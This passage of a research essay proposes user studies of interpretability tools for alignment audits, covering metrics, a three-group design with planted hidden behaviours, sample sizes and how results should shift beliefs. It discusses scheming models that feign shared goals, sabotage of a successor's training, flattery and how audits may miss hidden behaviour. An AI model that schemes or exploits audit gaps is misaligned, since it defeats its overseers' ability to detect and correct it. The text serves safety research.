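The makers of an immature tool can begin with tests that need no participants, as Doshi-Velez and Kim allow, and then involve people in stages:

1. Check without participants whether the tool's output is faithful to the model, stays much the same when they retrain the tool, and beats random baselines.
2. Watch about ten people use the tool and fix what goes wrong, without drawing conclusions about uplift.
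3. Have trained experts from outside the team look for planted behaviours, some with the tool and some without it.
4. Repeat the experiment with the professionals who are supposed to use the tool, after a fixed amount of training.
5. Test members of the public if the tool is meant for them.

A failure in the third stage is informative because a lack of training cannot explain it. Qualified experts are scarce, so each could audit several models, some with the tool and some without it. Comparing each expert's results with and without the tool removes much of the effect of differences in skill between experts.

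However, experts won't always benefit more than beginners, because they may already be able to find faults that a beginner would need the tool to find. Lincroft and colleagues reasonably tested PatchLens on non-experts without testing experts first, because the tool is meant to teach non-experts.

The amount of evidence to expect also depends on how new the tool is. For a novel invention, Greenberg and Buxton would accept proof that it can work at least once, which a good case study can provide. For a modest variation on something familiar, they want a hard test that the new version might well fail. By this standard, a case study would be enough for the first tool to describe activations in plain words, but another viewer for SAE features would need the harder test. Greenberg and Buxton also recommend the design critique, common in architecture schools, in which designers present unfinished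 work and colleagues challenge their assumptions. They do not accept a slick demonstration as a substitute for evaluation.

### Signs that a tool is ready

One practical sign is that people outside the team can use a fixed version with only a written guide, and that they interpret its output in the same way. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

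κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If outsiders can't agree on what a tool's output means, a large experiment would mostly measure their confusion. Cohen's κ measures how much two people agree beyond chance. If they each decide whether 100 outputs suggest a hidden behaviour, agree on 80 and would have agreed on 50 by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Two people can agree and both be wrong, so some of the outputs should come from models with a known planted behaviour.

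Toolmakers' own claims also suggest that some tools are ready to test on users. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research has produced few tools that make leading AI systems safer in practice, but they also write that an auditor who can probe a network directly "can be much more successful" at finding rare, high-stakes errors. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went much further, telling a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false and describe it as lobbying against AI regulation. Orgad and colleagues defend interpretability as a young field but also consider it already actionable in many scenarios. These views are compatible because some methods are further along than others. But a team that says its tool helps auditors today can't also say that the tool is too immature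 to test with them.

| Kind of tool | Worry that still applies | Sign that it is ready for a larger study |
|---|---|---|
| New idea with only a few possible testers | A small null result may unfairly discredit it | It works on several examples that its makers did not choose, and there are enough testers for adequate power |
| Research code that changes every few weeks | It may be out of date before the study ends | The makers are willing to freeze a version and recommend it to others |
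| Expert tool for patching or tracing circuits | Beginners would mostly test the interface and their training | Trained outsiders can complete set exercises without help |
| Prose descriptions of activations | They may be persuasive but false | They beat guesses made from the input text alone on cases with known answers |
| Public dashboard with a stable design | It may give false reassurance if the features or labels are wrong | It passes faithfulness checks, and pilot users can explain what it shows |

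## Which results would most change beliefs about oversight

A tool may help auditors find hidden faults, or it may only make them more confident in answers that are no better than before. A useful study has to distinguish these cases, so its organisers need to decide what to measure before they recruit anyone.

### What to measure

Barez and colleagues propose three measures of whether people benefit from an explanation. *Explanation utility* is the gain in people's ability to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs:

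explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The vertical bar means "given". If auditors predict 70 per cent of the hiring model's decisions correctly with a list of active features and 62 per cent without it, the explanation utility is 8 percentage points. *Debugging utility* applies the same subtraction to repairs:

debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

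The third measure is Cohen's κ, or a similar score of how much people agree about what an explanation means. Barez and colleagues also suggest asking people to identify the cause of a wrong output, and recording how long they take and how often they are right.

When the task is an audit, the "no explanation" group should have the best black-box tools available. Sheshadri and colleagues found that batches of varied prompts helped the agents they tested more than any internals-based tool did.

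The three measures also leave out false alarms. If every model in a study has a hidden bias, an auditor who always reports bias will look excellent. The organisers therefore need to include clean models and measure

false-alarm rate = P(auditor reports a hidden behaviour | nobody planted one)

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes for stroke patients, and mixed these with eight clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, using only the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. In 11 of those 21, Liu and Yang checked the first problem listed and did not find it in the model. Many of the other unexpected reports described real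 but small effects, so a model with no planted flaw may still have flaws. Markers should test each unexpected report on the model before counting it as a false alarm.

Suppose 1 in 20 models has a serious hidden fault, and a new tool raises detection from 50 to 70 per cent and false alarms from 10 to 20 per cent. In 1,000 models, auditors with the tool would find 35 of the 50 faulty ones instead of 25, but they would also wrongly flag 190 of the 950 sound ones instead of 95. The chance that a flagged model is faulty would fall from 21 to 16 per cent. The tool might still be worth using if flagged models are quick to check.

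Confidence matters most when an auditor is wrong, because someone who is unsure will probably ask for a second opinion, while someone who is certain may approve the model. Organisers can ask for a probability p that each answer is right, and average it over the wrong answers. This average can mislead on its own, though. If the tool helps auditors with the easier models, their remaining mistakes will come from harder ones. The organisers should therefore score every answer as well, for example with

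Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. This is a *proper* scoring rule, the type that Guo and colleagues recommend for studying beliefs, because people get the best expected score by stating what they really think. An auditor who is 70 per cent sure can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.25 if she claims to be either 50 or 90 per cent sure.

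GPT-6 Astra estimated how likely the unexpected patterns it had found were to hold for later patients. Its Brier score was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50 per cent" every time.

### A study with three groups

The following study is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run one like it. The organisers prepare 32 language models, each with a different planted behaviour, and 16 clean ones. They recruit 120 professional auditors from outside the team that made the tool, and randomly assign 40 to each of three groups:

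- **Black-box tools alone.** Auditors can chat with the model and send it large batches of prompts.
- **Black-box tools and a real viewer.** They also see which SAE features are active on any text, with the features' labels.
- **Black-box tools and a sham viewer.** They see the same display, but the organisers have shuffled the labels.

Each auditor investigates six models in random order, four with planted behaviours and two clean, and has two hours for each. After each model, the auditor says whether it has a hidden behaviour, describes the behaviour in a sentence if so, and states a probability of being right. Everyone receives training beforehand, and the two groups with a viewer receive the same training.

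The organisers shuffle the labels by giving each feature the label of another feature that is active about equally often. "Career break" might then appear whenever the model reads a cooking measurement. The sham group is necessary because even a meaningless explanation can change how people work, as randomly highlighted words did in the study of fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Random labels might also give auditors ideas, since an auditor who sees "career break" on an irrelevant text might still decide to test for it.

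The group with no viewer is just as necessary. The sham viewer's false labels could mislead auditors, which would make a useless real viewer look helpful by comparison.

Some auditors will notice that the labels don't fit, so the organisers should ask everyone at the end which viewer they think they had. If the viewer allowed steering, auditors could expose a false label by changing the feature and watching what happened. That is an advantage of steering, but it would make the sham easy to detect, so this first study uses a viewer that only displays features.

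The organisers shouldn't list the kinds of behaviour they have planted, as Liu and Yang did in their prompt, because almost all the work in an audit goes into thinking of the right hypothesis. Samuel Marks, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's 2025 audit game, makes this point in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). Once an auditor suspects that a model sabotages its successor's training, for instance, the suspicion is relatively easy to confirm.

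Markers should not know which group an answer came from, and the organisers should set the marking rules in advance and test them on pilot answers. Liu and Yang set their rules before the first audit and expected at most 10 per cent of the reported problems to fail their check. Instead, 60 per cent failed, mostly because the rule required larger effects than those GPT-6 Astra described. They also discovered, just in time, that their tool's error messages revealed the code that added the planted flaw.

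The pilot should include auditors without a viewer, as Guo and colleagues advise, to find out how much room there is for improvement. A viewer cannot add 20 percentage points if auditors already reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time with black-box tools.

### How many auditors and how many models

If each auditor investigated only one model, the number needed in each group would be

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

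where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. For a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, the top line is about 3.72 and the bottom line is 0.04, so n is 93. For a rise from 50 to 90 per cent, n is only 20, but for a rise from 50 to 60 per cent it is 388.

Bau Lab tells its students that even three to five participants are valuable. This is true for finding out how people misread a tool, but a test of uplift comparing five auditors with five others would reach significance only if one group had at least four more successes than the other.

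Giving each auditor several models reduces the number of people needed. But one auditor's results are not independent of each other, because a skilled auditor will tend to succeed repeatedly and a weak one to fail repeatedly. If n is the number of audits, m the number per auditor and ρ the correlation between one auditor's results, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Liu and Yang used this formula for repeated audits of the same model. Their three audits of each model always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the 72 audits counted as only 24. For human auditors, these are the numbers needed in each group to detect a rise from 50 to 70 per cent:

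| Planted models per auditor | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 4 | 24 | 38 | 59 | 93 |
| 8 | 12 | 28 | 53 | 93 |

If 40 auditors each examine four models, they produce 160 audits, equivalent to 100 independent audits at an assumed ρ of 0.2. This design reduces the number of auditors needed but not the total hours. The whole study, including the clean models, would take 1,440 hours of auditing, or $144,000 at $100 an hour.

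Results for the same model are not independent either. In a comment on the post by Marks, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger predicted that a method will often succeed either almost always or almost never on a given planted behaviour. In the extreme case, all 40 auditors in a group would succeed or all would fail on each model, and only the number of models would matter. To produce a significant result, the viewer would then have to turn at least six models from failures into successes and none from successes into failures. A 20-point uplift would turn about 6 of the 32 models into successes, but a study with only ten models would have almost no chance of a significant result.

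Building that many models could cost more than paying the auditors. Marks estimates that the model for the 2025 game took 8 to 12 person-months, and that he could now make one of similar quality in 1.5 to 3. At that rate, 32 models would take four to eight person-years. Organisers could save money by starting with the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench*, but some auditors might recognise them.

The organisers should first test whether auditors do better with the real viewer than with black-box tools alone, and compare the real viewer with the sham viewer only if they do. Liu and Yang also tested their two main questions in a fixed order, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent. An advantage over the sham viewer may be harder to show. If auditors succeeded 57 per cent of the time with false labels and 70 per cent with real ones, the study would need about 215 independent audits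 per group, more than twice what it has.

### Which models to use

A badly made test model can distort the result. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that showed the same planted behaviour equally often, about 71 per cent of the time. The logit lens revealed the behaviour more often in the model that could still hold a normal conversation than in the one that repeated itself. Across 19 such models, the logit lens tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. An auditor might also notice that a damaged model was odd without any tool.

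The researchers recommend comparing each planted model with the original on knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and activations. They also suggest blending the weights of the two:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_planted

Here q lies between 0 and 1. A lower q makes the model more normal but weakens the planted behaviour, so the organisers have to check that enough of it remains.

Better training may not solve a problem that participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* raised about *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. If organisers may use only simple training to plant such behaviour, interpretability tools might find it more easily than they would find real scheming. If organisers may use any method, they could hide the behaviour from the tools more thoroughly than a real scheming model would. It is hard to know where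 between these extremes a fair test lies.

The study therefore needs a second session with behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues have released a suitable set of questions about whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They found the answers by generating 30 responses with and without the change. A change counts as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by at most 15. Auditors in all three groups could answer the same questions, which would measure explanation utility. They couldn't have access to the model in this session, because they could use it to test the change directly.

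### Which results should move people most

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the viewer gives auditors a 20-point uplift, and a proponent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance. By the calculation in the previous section, a positive result at 80 per cent power would change the sceptic's estimate much more than the proponent's, while a null result would change the proponent's more. In general, a result should change people's beliefs more if they did not expect it and if it has few other explanations. The ranking below is an analysis based on that principle, not a published finding, and a reasonable person could swap neighbouring rows.

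| Rank | Result | Effect on a sceptic | Effect on a proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear uplift over black-box tools | Large, in favour | Small, in favour |
| 2 | Well-powered null result among trained users | Small, against | Large, against |
| 3 | Sham labels work as well as real ones | Small, against | Large, against the labels |
| 4 | Uplift does not carry over to unplanted behaviours | Small, against | Moderate, against use in real audits |
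| 5 | More confidence without more accuracy | Small, against | Moderate, against giving auditors this version |
| 6 | People add nothing to an agent with the same tool | Very small | Small, mostly about who should use the tool |

**Clear uplift over black-box tools** would change beliefs most because sceptics have asked for this evidence. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, they wanted to see researchers do something useful with interpretability and compare it seriously with other methods. One participant would be "shocked and very impressed" if interpretability could explain, for example, why a model refused a request. The test would be whether the explanation let researchers make strong predictions, such as identifying innocent-looking prompts that the model would refuse.

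Marks would accept evidence from AI agents. He wrote that he and his colleagues would probably be convinced to use tools that disturb a model's activations to provoke revealing behaviour before releasing future models if those tools improved an auditing agent's performance. Roger set a higher standard. He cared much less about a rise from 50 to 60 per cent than about whether a tool "obviously helps a ton". Marks replied that he probably takes smaller gains more seriously.

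A proponent with modest hopes would learn less from a clear uplift. In 2025, Neel Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. A 20-point uplift is roughly what someone with that view would expect.

Even if a study found a large uplift, an audit that found nothing would not show that a model is safe. If the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent and auditors detect 50 per cent of hidden behaviours, a clean report is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely for a sound model as for one with a hidden behaviour. At 70 per cent detection the ratio is 3, and at 90 per cent it is 9. One sceptic in the dialogue doubted that interpretability would ever provide evidence against scheming with a likelihood ratio above 10. These ratios also apply to real scheming only if auditors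 find it as often as they find planted behaviour. A commenter on Marks's post would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if auditors found the planted problem every time, because a capable model might exploit whatever the audit missed.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to any use of audit scores to guide the field. He argued that great science produces new ways of understanding a subject, which nobody can compare by score, and that a bad metric is worse than none. Marks agreed about bad metrics, but answered that solving a problem no one else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real. Ngo's objection is strongest against making audit scores the goal of all alignment research, and much weaker against testing a viewer whose makers say it helps auditors.

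**A well-powered null result among trained users** should shift a proponent's beliefs almost as far in the other direction. If the two groups did equally well in the proposed study, the 95 per cent confidence interval would exclude an uplift of more than about 14 points, and a lack of training could not explain the result. A sceptic would be less surprised, because Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people explanations, that found the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

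The null result would apply only to the one viewer tested, and another tool might still work. The organisers would also have to show that the planted models were in good condition, because the logit lens depended so much on this.

**If sham labels worked as well as real ones** and both versions of the viewer beat black-box tools alone, the result would be awkward for the viewer's makers. Auditors would have good reason to use the viewer, but the SAE's account of the model would not be why it helped. Perhaps the display slowed auditors down or gave them ideas, and a list of random topics might do the same with almost no effort. The features may still contain useful information that auditors failed to extract, so the makers should check whether an ideal reader could have done better before they abandon the SAE.

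**Uplift that does not carry over to unplanted behaviours** would matter a great deal in practice, because real audits look for faults that nobody planted. It ranks fourth only because there is already reason to expect it. Internals-based tools did not help the agents in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, who suggest that planted behaviours leave unusually obvious traces. For example, when researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can often find the word by looking for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation. But when a misleading name in some code leads a model to make an ordinary mistake, the name is already in the conversation, so nothing looks out of place.

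Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which researchers had used an NLA to explain a model's behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The causes were still correct, but people might have thought of them without the NLA.

If the uplift did not carry over, the viewer might still be able to expose a scheming model, because a secret goal might resemble a planted behaviour more than a coding mistake. Marks thinks it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence came from planted behaviours, and suggests auditing models whose faults became known after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users. Auditors may remember those faults, though, and nobody has a complete list of what they should find. An uplift that carried over to such models would still be stronger evidence than any result in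 the table.

**More confidence without more accuracy** would be a reason to withhold a tool from auditors until its makers had fixed it. Suppose both groups are right half the time, but auditors with the viewer say they are 85 per cent sure and those without it say 60 per cent. The Brier score would worsen from 0.26 to 0.37. The slightly higher trust in Karny and colleagues' chatbot study is a weak hint of this risk. Karvonen and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker AI models predict what would happen, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

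This result would provide little evidence about whether the features are accurate. The makers might solve the problem by showing how often each label is wrong, and then repeat the test.

**A finding that people add nothing to an agent with the same tool** would change beliefs least, because the tool could still be valuable to the agent. Testing this requires two more conditions, one where the agent audits the models alone and one where auditors work with the agent and can overrule it. Ryan Greenblatt, also commenting on Marks's post, thought a tool might help an agent a lot by reducing the effort an audit takes, but help people only marginally because they could just try harder.

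If the agent is honest and competent, an auditor who accepts every report will do as well as one who examines the evidence, so the result wouldn't show that people can stop checking the agent. The organisers could tell the two kinds of auditor apart by inserting some false reports and counting how many each auditor approves, with and without the viewer.
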